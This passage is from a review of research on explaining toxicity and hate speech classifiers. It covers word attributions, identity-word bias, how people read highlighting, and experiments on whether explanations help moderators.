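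In one friendly English post, SRA put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed racial term and correctly labelled the post as normal. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to recognise the context. But attention has no sign, so the list can't show whether the term counted for or against that label, and a reader would see the term given as the reason the post is harmless.

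### Identity words

If a classifier flags a harmless comment because it contains the word "Muslim", a faithful list will include that word. People would not have marked it, so the list gets a low score for overlap. The low score reflects the classifier's bias rather than a fault in the explanation.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on about 24,000 Gab posts and used Sampling-and-Occlusion to rank words by their average effect. The top twenty included slurs, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". They also included "nitrous", which few annotators would mark as hateful, and "niro". These two probably ranked high because BERT splits words into fragments and both start with the same fragment as a racial slur.

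The strange list was informative. Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times texts containing identity words, and BERT labelled 22% of them as hate speech. One of the flagged texts was about "black against black" ethnic hatred in Africa. They retrained BERT with a penalty on the importance scores of 25 identity words. A strong penalty reduced false alarms to 10% and lowered F1 on Gab posts only slightly, from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the identity words from the data reduced false alarms by the same amount but lowered F1 to 63.4, because the classifier missed more hate speech.

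Commercial services have had the same problem. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports a 2024 audit of five of them that used SHAP to explain their errors. The words "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among those that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms. For Google's text moderation service, 26 of the top 50 words were identity words. Perspective had less trouble with neutral sentences that named a group.

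Comparing lists with HateXplain's marks would miss much of this bias. The bias does its harm through false alarms, but annotators marked no words in posts that most of them considered normal, so a false alarm's list has no marks to be compared with. In hateful posts, annotators often marked the identity word, as all three did with "islamic" in the post about immigration. This was reasonable, since the post is hateful partly because of whom it attacks. But a classifier that flags every mention of Islam would also list "islamic", and the comparison would count the word as fully correct.

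A list that looks right can also hide bias. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to give identity words low attribution scores, which reduced several kinds of bias. Afterwards, attention weights were much worse at identifying the remaining biased predictions, especially if the training had targeted attention, but leave-one-out scores still worked. In a small test with 48 comments, they also asked people to judge from explanations how biased each prediction was. Judgments based on the explanations people found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured bias, compared with 0.40 for attention weights, which people found hardest to interpret.

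### Uses for marked words

Human rationales may still be worth collecting, because they can improve the classifier. Mathew and colleagues' method raised BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and its subgroup AUC from 0.762 to 0.807. They credit the identity words that people marked, which may have helped the classifier learn when a mention of a group is part of an attack. The classifier became fairer, but its attention-based lists matched people's marks less closely after this training. SRA made the lists far more plausible but did not change bias.

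Marked words can also record what a policy requires. If a site bans attacks on people because of their religion, a moderator needs to find a target, a religion and an attack, and a list containing only "idiot" does not establish that the rule applies. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a system by Calabrese, Ross and Lapata that extracts the words naming the target and the protected characteristic, among other things, and uses a fixed rule to derive the type of abuse from what it finds. The verdict is then actually based on the extracted words, although why the system extracted them is still unexplained.

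*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) trains a classifier's attention on words that experts marked as expressing moral concerns such as harm, fairness or loyalty. The classifier also predicts which concerns a post involves, and a reader can check these against the rules. But the method uses the same kind of attention training as SRA, so the highlighted words need the same deletion tests before anyone treats them as the classifier's reasons.

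### Hate without a hateful word

Any standard based on marked words assumes that there are words to mark. One HateXplain post compares letting refugees into a country to letting "rabid foxes" into a chicken coop. Annotators marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". None of these words is an insult to refugees, and the list leaves out "like", which makes the comparison. SRA's attention moved towards the metaphor, and its probability for hate speech rose from 7% without the marks to 39%, but it still predicted the wrong label, "offensive".

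Classifiers often miss such posts. In the 2024 audit, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset whose statements are mostly implicit, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Words such as "lucky" and "protect" did the most to make the missed statements look harmless. A moderator would never see a word list for these statements, because the site would not have flagged them.

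Kennedy and colleagues quote an even harder example, a post whose writer reports that Donald Trump drew criticism for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes" and adds, "He was simply speaking the truth." The first sentence could come from a newspaper, and the post is prejudiced because of the second, which contains no offensive word. An annotator could mark "shitholes", although a newspaper would have printed it too, or "truth", although it would make no sense on a word list.

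## How readers interpret word lists

Readers can misunderstand what a classifier did even when the explanation is faithful. A deletion test can show that "idiot" mattered more to the classifier than "fat", but not whether a moderator who reads the explanation will understand that.

### What people read into highlighting

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this for highlighting, where a darker colour means a higher attribution score. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, coloured as if to explain a sentiment classifier. The crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

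The colours were actually random, and each person saw different ones. Long words were therefore no more likely to be dark than short ones, so anyone who went by colour alone would rate both the same on average. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted the 7,500 ratings from the word's colour and other properties of the word and sentence. If word length still helped to predict the ratings, it was distorting how people read the colours.

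Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the highlighting as intended. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences, and rose gradually over the 150 sentences without levelling off. The same colour got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker, which suggests that people compare colours with each other rather than with a fixed scale.

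People's own opinions also affected the ratings. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than their colours justified. One participant could not see why a full stop would be important and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Schuff and colleagues think people partly replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them. Readers of a toxicity explanation would then give more weight to insults than to words like "you". A moderator could easily miss that Claude Haiku tends to flag friendly comments containing "you", even if the highlighting showed this correctly.

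Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then in English with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. The last study also tested two corrections. In the first, they used their statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words lighter and the underrated ones darker. In the second, they replaced the colours with bars, shown separately from the text on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

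Bars removed the effect of word length on the ratings, while adjusted colours replaced it with a different word-length effect that was just as distorting. With adjusted colours, the ratings no longer drifted as people saw more sentences, although ordinary highlighting produced no significant drift in this study either. Most of the other effects remained with both corrections, including the influence of darker words elsewhere in the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to remove.

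Bars may also have drawbacks. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared several ways of displaying attention scores on medical documents, and people found bar length the most frustrating and effortful to use.

### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers studied whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. In one experiment, 64 people saw random colours, and in another, 36 people saw colours based on SHAP values from a real model.

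With random colours, the rating of a moderately dark "York" in "New York" moved towards the colour of "New", so a darker "New" made "York" look more important. When the two words did not form a phrase, the effect reversed, and a darker neighbour made the rated word look less important. With SHAP values, the only significant influence came from the word on the right within a phrase, which pulled the ratings of faint words towards its own colour and pushed those of moderately dark words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related, whereas random colours are not.

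The colour of "fat" could change how important "idiot" looks in "big fat idiot", but it's hard to say in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a "proof of existence" and advise designers to test their own displays.

Their data also provide a check on the earlier results. A dash means that the study reported no result for that property.

| Did it affect ratings? | Schuff and colleagues: English, random | German, random | English, integrated gradients | Jacovi and colleagues: English, random | English, SHAP |
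|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the word's colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | – | No | – | – |

Of these properties, only word length distorted the ratings every time. The evidence is weakest for the effect of a word's meaning, which would matter most for insults. But none of the studies used toxic comments, and people may have stronger opinions about a slur than about "amazing".

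### Words that display wrongly

In some languages, readers of these explanations may not be able to make out the words. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, studied SHAP and LIME charts for hate speech and offensive language classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, all written from right to left. The attribution scores were correct, but Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, put the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, it also failed to join the letters.

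Zia and Malik measured the problem by drawing 200 words per language as chart labels, reading them back with text-recognition software and counting the errors. A character error rate of 0 means the software recovered the word perfectly, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost nothing. They also tested their own tool, SHAP-RTL, and a common workaround that reshapes and reorders the letters before Matplotlib draws them.

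| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8, default | Matplotlib 3.10.8, workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0, default | Matplotlib 3.11.0, workaround | SHAP-RTL, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, mostly fixes the default labels. It also breaks the workaround, because Matplotlib now reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. A site that relied on the workaround could therefore get unreadable charts again after an update, with no error message. The workaround never worked for Urdu, because it substitutes characters that the usual Urdu font does not contain.

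The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mainly from the recognition software, which also struggles with large, correctly drawn words in those languages. No people took part in the test, and a Hebrew speaker could probably decipher a reversed word because Hebrew letters do not join. The Hebrew labels may therefore have been more readable than 0.842 suggests. Even with SHAP-RTL, the charts still run from left to right.

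### Taking the words out of the sentence

A plain list avoids some of these problems. Web browsers display right-to-left text correctly, so a moderation page that prints the words as ordinary text doesn't need Matplotlib. A plain list also has no coloured areas, so word length should matter less, and it separates the words from their neighbours in the sentence. But neither Schuff and colleagues nor Jacovi and colleagues tested plain lists, and readers would presumably still have opinions about which words should matter.

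A plain word list leaves out each word's weight and context, as an example in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) shows. The writer of a Wikipedia comment complains that political correctness has put "Bastard, a perfectly good word for centuries" off limits, and asks where it will end. LIME's three highest-scoring words for "toxic" were "Bastard" (0.829), "perfectly" (0.030) and "Where" (0.020). In a plain list, these look like three reasons, although the first has about 28 times the weight of the second. The list also doesn't show that the writer was discussing the word "bastard" rather than insulting someone with it.

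Very short excerpts can be poor explanations even when a model has selected them. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people tried to guess a model's verdict on a film review from part of the text. They were right 61% of the time when shown the 10% that the model had picked out, compared with 63% for a random 10%. The benefit of showing more text began to level off only at about 40%, whereas three words from a fifty-word comment are 6%. A blunt insult probably reveals more than a few words of a film review, and a moderator normally has the whole comment. Still, the result is a reason to include the comment wherever the list is sent.

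Highlighting shows the words in context, so the moderator doesn't have to search for them in a long comment, but it doesn't explain why they matter. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, wanted more selective highlighting, with notes on why particular words were important. Zia and Malik provide similar notes for hate speech, using a language model to turn the attribution scores into a short explanation in the reader's language. They have not yet tested whether these explanations are faithful, and a fluent explanation of an inaccurate list could mislead the moderator more than the list alone.

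### Predicting what a classifier will do

Ratings of single words show how people read an explanation, but not whether they learn anything about the classifier. Forward simulation tests this by asking people to predict the classifier's output. In the design from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people first make predictions without explanations, then study explanations and predict again. The explanations must come from texts that aren't in the test because, as *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes, they might otherwise give away the answer. For example, someone who sees "idiot" and "moron" listed as reasons can guess that the classifier labeled the text toxic with little understanding of how it works.

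In a variant called counterfactual simulation, people predict what the model would do if the text changed. A writer with one chance to reword a comment needs to make a similar prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, LIME improved both kinds of prediction for data in tables, but people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with the counterfactual questions.

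Results for text have been less encouraging. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people already predicted the model's output well without explanations, and seeing the explanations barely changed their accuracy.

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) found a case where people got worse at predicting a detector's labels. The 36 participants, who all had a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a text as human-written or machine-generated. Each participant worked with one of three detectors and saw explanations from one method (LIME, SHAP or Anchor). Anchor gives rules of the form "if the text contains these words, the detector will usually label it machine-generated". Participants also rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation would help them predict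 the detector's behaviour.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | p-value | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −13.12% | 0.006 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +3.07% | 0.551 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.67% | 1.000 | 2.51 |

People who saw LIME explanations became 13.12% worse at predicting the detector's decisions, a fall of about ten percentage points, yet they gave the highest ratings. LIME also received the highest ratings on two other questions, one about whether people understood the decision and one about whether they understood how the detector worked.

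Only twelve people saw LIME explanations. Each made 18 predictions per round, and the number of correct predictions fell from 160 out of 216 to 139. The p-value is probably too low, because the significance test treats each person's 18 predictions as independent. Accuracy fell for all three detectors, but none of the three falls was significant by itself. No group repeated the task without explanations, but tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall, since people who saw SHAP or Anchor did the same task without getting worse.

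It's also unclear whether people misread LIME's lists or the lists were wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues made documents that mixed human-written and machine-generated sentences, then checked whether the top-ranked word came from the kind of text the detector had predicted. SHAP's top word did 69% of the time and LIME's 55%, no better than the 57% for random scores. Repeated runs of LIME on the same text also gave inconsistent results. The study is therefore better evidence that people can't recognise an unhelpful explanation than that they misunderstand faithful ones. Length could also have mattered, because LIME displayed only ten words while SHAP scored every word.

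The fall in accuracy may not carry over to toxicity classifiers. A detector of machine-generated text can rely on patterns of word choice that few people know about, so its explanations are hard to generalise from. Most people can already guess that a toxicity classifier will react to "idiot", so explanations can do less to help or mislead them. The risk of misleading them is greater when the classifier behaves unexpectedly, for instance by flagging harmless comments that contain "Muslim" or "you". The mismatch between ratings and performance is more likely to carry over, because *Evaluating Explainable AI* found a similar mismatch with other tasks.

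### The evidence for toxicity and hate speech

No published forward-simulation study appears to show people explanations of a toxicity or hate speech classifier and then test how well they predict its output on new comments. The nearest is Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*. Their BERT classifier detected counter speech (replies that oppose hate) in YouTube comments with 73% accuracy. People guessed its classifications of five sentences, first from the text alone and then with highlighting from LIME, integrated gradients and an attention-based method. Their guesses were at least 12.9% more accurate with highlighting.

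The highlighting may have given away the answers, because it was on the same sentences that people were judging. People also saw the same five sentences each time, always starting without highlighting, so they could have improved through practice. The classifier was right about all five, so the test did not measure whether people could anticipate its mistakes. As with the text detectors, people's impressions were a poor guide to what helped them. They were most confident without any highlighting (3.6 out of 5) and least confident with integrated gradients (2.7), which helped them most. In a separate task, they rated LIME the most helpful.

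Nimmo and colleagues used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to review up to 100 comments. Each comment had LIME's ten most important words highlighted and a bar chart of their weights below it. Afterwards, people rated how well they understood the system and took a quiz on it, including questions about what it would predict from particular words. The ratings had almost no correlation with the quiz scores (0.014). People who thought they understood the system trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.204), while their quiz scores had almost no relation to trust (0.029). Everyone saw explanations, so the study can't show whether LIME improved anyone's understanding.

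## Experiments with people judging comments

A word list could help moderators judge an individual comment, ideally by showing when the classifier has made a mistake, even if it doesn't teach them how the classifier works in general. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, looked for this benefit in an experiment with 480 crowdworkers. Contrary to their expectations, the explanations did not help people detect the classifier's mistakes.

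### A classifier with many mistakes

Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so Carton and colleagues asked participants to guess what share of other people had called it toxic, which has a right answer. The options were under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% and over 75%. To find the answers, the researchers had 54 people rate each of 96 Wikipedia comments on the form from the original toxicity data. The 480 participants then guessed the answers for 48 comments each and earned $1.25 plus five cents for every correct guess.

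The classifier was right on 86% of ordinary comments from this dataset, but the researchers picked comments for the experiment so that it was right on only half. When a classifier is more accurate than people, an explanation can improve their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the classifier. Here, people could benefit only by overruling the classifier's mistakes more often than its correct answers.

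The classifier did even worse than planned. The researchers had picked the comments using the original labels, but the classifier was right only 37.5% of the time when judged against the new ratings. People with no help were right 54.4% of the time (random guessing would give 25%). This gap made the test harsher than intended, since Carton and colleagues think explanations are most likely to help when people and the classifier are about equally accurate.

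### Highlighting that leaves nothing toxic unmarked

The explanations were words highlighted in red in the comment, chosen by a model that Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had introduced in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*. In this model, the highlighting is part of the classifier itself, whereas LIME and SHAP explain a classifier that has already been trained. A generator network highlights some of the words, and a predictor network scores the comment from those words alone.

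With only these two networks and a penalty on long highlighting, the model has no reason to mark more than it needs. For "you idiot, you moron", marking "idiot" would be enough to justify a high score, and a writer who saw the result might conclude that "moron" was fine. The 2018 paper therefore adds a third network, an adversary, which tries to predict the score from the *unmarked* words. The generator learns to minimise

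$$[f(x,z)-y]^2 + \lambda_1\lVert z\rVert + \lambda_1\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| + \lambda_3\,[f_2(x,1-z)-f_2(x,0)]^2$$

Here $x$ is the comment, $y$ is the share of raters who objected to it, and $z$ holds a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor is $f$ and the adversary is $f_2$. The first term penalises wrong scores, the second penalises marking many words, and the third penalises marking scattered words rather than whole phrases. The fourth compares the adversary's output for the unmarked words with its output for a blank comment. If the generator leaves "moron" unmarked, the adversary can classify the comment as an attack, and the penalty rises.

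The adversary could use the gaps in a comment as a sign that it contained something worth marking. To prevent this, during training the researchers put the gaps in half of the comments where another comment's marks fell, generally pairing toxic comments with harmless ones. They also set the score for a comment with no marked words to 0.05, so that an absence of highlighting would mean "not toxic".

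Forty students marked the personal attacks in 1,089 Wikipedia comments. The model's highlighting had a token F1 of 0.53 against the words that most of them marked, which is close to the average student's 0.55 and higher than LIME's 0.33. Adding the adversary raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58.

The highlighting is also faithful in one respect, because the predictor scores only the marked words. But the generator uses the whole comment to select those words, and nothing explains the selection. An unmarked word can still affect the score by changing which other words the generator marks.

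The 2020 experiment used three kinds of highlighting. Full highlighting showed everything the generator had marked. Partial highlighting showed only the phrase that, by itself, gave the most accurate score. Keyword highlighting marked every occurrence of words, such as "morons", that had high weights in a separate linear model trained on the same data.

### No gain in accuracy

Each row of the table gives the averages for 80 people. A false negative is a toxic comment that someone judged non-toxic, and a false positive is the reverse.

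| Shown with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlighting | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlighting | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
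| Prediction and partial highlighting | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

When people could see the classifier's prediction, their accuracy was 0.525 without highlighting and 0.524 with it. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the classifier from 43% to 54%. Agreement rose both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong, so people became more accurate on the comments it classified correctly and less accurate on the others. Highlighting didn't help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

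People who saw a prediction judged comments faster with highlighting (9.95 seconds per comment) than without it (11.87 seconds), a significant difference (p = 0.032). The difference remained when the researchers excluded 22 people with unusually low accuracy. But the prediction itself had slowed people down, presumably because they stopped to compare it with their own opinion. People who saw only the comment took 10.16 seconds and had the highest accuracy of any group, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. On these results, a site with no other reason to show moderators the prediction could leave out both the prediction and the highlighting.

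### Fewer false alarms, more missed toxicity

Highlighting without a prediction led people to miss more toxic comments (the false negative rate rose from 0.276 to 0.353) and to misjudge fewer non-toxic comments as toxic (the false positive rate fell from 0.179 to 0.133). Both changes were significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted text and paid less attention to the rest, which sometimes contained the toxic part. The classifier missed about 40% of the toxic comments, and those would have had little or no highlighting.

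A further comparison supports this. When people could see the prediction, highlighting made them less likely to agree with a "toxic" prediction and more likely to agree with a "non-toxic" one. They were willing to decide that a marked word wasn't so bad, but they rarely questioned a comment with no marks. The overall error rates changed less here, however. The false negative rate rose from 0.315 to 0.337 and the false positive rate fell from 0.160 to 0.139, and neither change was significant.

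Whether highlighting reduces total errors depends on how many of the comments are toxic. Highlighting alone added 7.7 misses per 100 toxic comments and removed 4.6 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. If those rates held elsewhere, highlighting would reduce total errors when fewer than about 37% of comments were toxic and increase them when more were. In a random sample of comments, the toxic share is far below 37%. In a queue of flagged comments, it is probably higher than 37%, since 63% of the flags from Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier were correct.

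The rates might not hold in a moderation queue, however, where every comment has a high score. Nearly all of them would contain highlighting, so moderators would seldom see the unhighlighted comments that people in the experiment trusted too much. They could still miss a threat at the end of a long comment because the highlighting drew their attention to a swear word at the beginning.

### Keywords from a different model

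The keywords came from a simpler model, not from the classifier whose predictions people saw. They show which words the simpler model associates with toxicity, so any match with the words that influenced the classifier is a coincidence. Yet people did about as well with keywords as with full highlighting. Accuracy was 0.518 with keywords and 0.524 with highlighting, and time was 9.88 seconds with keywords and 9.95 with highlighting.

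This shows that highlighting can be useful without being faithful to the classifier. Its one benefit was speed, and people got the same benefit from words that didn't explain the prediction. Pointing to the rude parts of a comment was apparently enough. A site that wants only faster reading could therefore use a dictionary, which needs no extra runs of the classifier. But a dictionary contains no information about what the classifier did, so it wouldn't help moderators notice when "Muslim" or "you" has caused a false alarm.

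But the comparison between the kinds of highlighting is weak. The classifier predicted that about half of the comments were non-toxic, and on those all three kinds marked little or nothing. Any difference had to come from the other half, where the three would often have marked the same insult. If faithful highlighting had improved accuracy by six points on the highlighted comments, the average improvement over all comments would have been three points, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. Carton and colleagues say that future studies may need to choose comments on which the methods differ. False alarms caused by harmless words would be a good place to start, since a dictionary and a faithful explanation would usually mark different words in those comments.

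### How much the null result rules out

The researchers chose the number of participants to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, which implies a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points in either direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that highlighting doesn't improve accuracy by five points or more under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out a gain of two or three points.

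The error rates in the table suggest that highlighting did not help people make a plain choice between toxic and non-toxic either. If half of the comments were toxic, as the researchers intended, people who saw a prediction got 23.8% of these choices wrong both with highlighting and without it. Highlighting might have been expected to help more with this choice than with deciding whether 60% or 80% of people would object to a comment, which is hard because it requires predicting how people will take "morons", not because the word is hard to find.

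Other limits are more serious. The participants were untrained, saw comments outside their conversations, and predicted how most people would judge them instead of applying a site's rules, as professional moderators do. The instructions warned them that the classifier was "not entirely reliable", and they would soon have noticed its errors. People might have trusted both the predictions and the highlighting more if the classifier had been right 86% of the time. The highlighting also had no lighter shades for less important words and didn't mark words that lowered the score.

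Freitas dos Santos and colleagues tested shading and a word list, and also found no significant effect on people's ratings. They asked 114 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each of 20 sentences was misogynistic or racist. People rated each sentence first by itself and then with an explanation. One group of 38 saw the shaded sentence, another saw a list of the top words from the whole training set, and the third saw both. The estimated effects were −0.22 for shading and −0.02 for each of the other two layouts, with standard errors of about 0.6.

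Those standard errors are large, so the result rules out very little. The researchers had planned for a difference of 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered large. By the same calculation, groups of 38 have less than a 60% chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5.

The analysis may also have lost most of the benefit of asking everyone twice. It reports 38 degrees of freedom for differences between sentences, which makes sense for 20 sentences only if it counted each one as two separate sentences, one without an explanation and one with it. If so, it could hardly distinguish the effect of an explanation from ordinary differences between sentences, and could have missed even a fairly consistent shift.

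People who have just rated a sentence may also repeat their answer to be consistent, and many of these sentences were blunt. One participant wrote that the scores mostly "confirmed my thoughts". Another complained that the highlighting had missed the phrase "big lipped". Freitas dos Santos and colleagues think explanations are useful here because people who notice such a gap can report it to the developers, even if their own rating stays the same. Since there was no correct rating, the study measured whether explanations persuade people, not whether they make people's ratings more accurate.

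Neither experiment tested the simplest version of a word list, a comment with its own top three words printed beside it.

### Explanations in sentences

Some toxic posts contain no offensive word to highlight. In one, the writer tells someone to "get one of the boys to carry that out" because it is "too heavy for you". A list of "boys" and "heavy" wouldn't help a moderator much, but a sentence could explain that the post assumes women are weak.

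In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested such sentences on 454 crowdworkers, who judged this post and 29 others. Ten posts were easy. The other 20 had fooled a classifier, ten because they were subtly toxic and ten because they looked toxic but were harmless, such as angry posts full of swearing. One group of crowdworkers saw no explanations, a second saw only the name of the group that the post targeted, a third saw explanations written by the language model GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw explanations written by the researchers.

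The researchers' own explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic, and 4.7 points overall. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts for GPT-3.5's explanations, but this doesn't fit the accuracies given later in the paper. On those posts, people were right 64.1% of the time with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. If the researchers' explanations added 7.2 points, people were right 56.9% of the time without explanations, so GPT-3.5's didn't help. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5's explanations added about five points on the harmless posts.

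GPT-3.5's mistakes probably account for much of this. It explained four of the ten subtly toxic posts as if they were harmless. On one of these, 39.8% of people who read its explanation gave the right answer, compared with 55.4% of those who read none. When GPT-3.5 was right, its explanation could help as much as an expert's. On a post with a stereotype about transgender people, its explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points, compared with 18.4 for the expert's.

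The expert explanations were always right and more or less revealed the answer. One for a harmless post was "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". As expected, they helped, but people still got a surprising 36% of the subtly toxic posts wrong with a correct explanation on the screen. No group saw the correct verdict without reasoning, so the study can't show how much the reasoning added.

The experts wrote these explanations from their own understanding of the posts, so the explanations did not describe a classifier's decision either. The study used sentences instead of the highlighting in the 2020 experiment, but its hints were also always right, whereas the 2020 hints came from a classifier that was usually wrong.

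People took a median of 10.6 seconds per post without an explanation and about 15 seconds with a full-sentence explanation. Those who saw only the name of the targeted group, usually one or two words, were also about four seconds slower, and Zhang and colleagues found no improvement in their accuracy. Of this group-name condition's participants, 56% called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who read full sentences. This condition is the closest the study came to a word list, although the group's name need not appear in the post. People seem to have spent the extra time working out why the group was relevant.

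### Persuasive but wrong

Unlike a highlighted word, an explanation in sentences can argue for a verdict, which is a disadvantage when the verdict is wrong. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, measured the effect with 100 tweets from HateXplain. They prompted GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. GPT-3 wrote both explanations. For example, it argued that a tweet asking for a ban on Nazis was hateful because it downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology.

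A total of 2,400 crowdworkers took part, and they rated the hatefulness of the tweets from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings with GPT-3's short explanations:

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Wrong explanations moved the ratings by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its wrong explanations had no significant effect on the average ratings, possibly because the extra steps showed how strained the argument was.

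Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This is probably an overestimate. Only three people rated each tweet with a given explanation, and a tweet counted as misclassified if their majority verdict differed from that of three other people who had seen no explanation. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree even without explanations, especially on borderline tweets, and HateXplain's annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets in the sample. A second group without explanations would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of the explanations' effect.

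Showing both explanations didn't shift the averages, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard. But it cancels the influence of good arguments as well as bad ones, so it isn't obviously better than showing nothing. The combined text is also long. The step-by-step version averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll to the end.

### Newer experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 highlighting experiment with a current classifier. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of toxicity tools for software developers, describes a tool that highlights toxic words in code review comments. The review found no controlled study in that field testing whether highlighting helps reviewers more than the verdict alone. Recent experiments have mostly tested explanatory sentences written by language models.

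*ComplLLM* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply was toxic in each of 28 conversations. They always saw an earlier verdict from one demographic group of annotators. Their answers counted as right if they matched the majority verdict of all annotators. With only the earlier verdict, people were right 49.8% of the time. Adding an AI system's prediction did not improve their accuracy (48.2%), but adding short cues raised it to 60.9%. Each cue named a pattern, such as "promotes violence", quoted a brief excerpt from the conversation and explained the pattern in one sentence.

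These cues resemble a word list with a reason attached, since the excerpt points to the relevant words as highlighting does. The experiment doesn't show whether the excerpt mattered, because it had no condition with the excerpt alone. Accuracy was only 48.0% with features from another method, which also described patterns but did not use the earlier verdict.

The researchers trained a language model to find the cues that would best help people correct the earlier verdict. The successful cues were therefore not explanations of a classifier's decision and didn't need to be faithful to one. The conversations in the experiment must also have been unusual. Across the whole dataset, the earlier verdict was right 84.7% of the time, so on typical conversations people could have beaten every group in the experiment by copying it.

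Other studies have also found, as the GPT-3 experiment did, that people move towards a language model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers doing a subjective labelling task anchored on the model's suggestions. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles, and GPT's explanations made them more confident and moved them towards its answers, including ones that differed from the reference labels. The fluency of an explanation doesn't help people spot such errors. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a study of a hate speech detection system, annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the classification was wrong, but still found their fluency acceptable.

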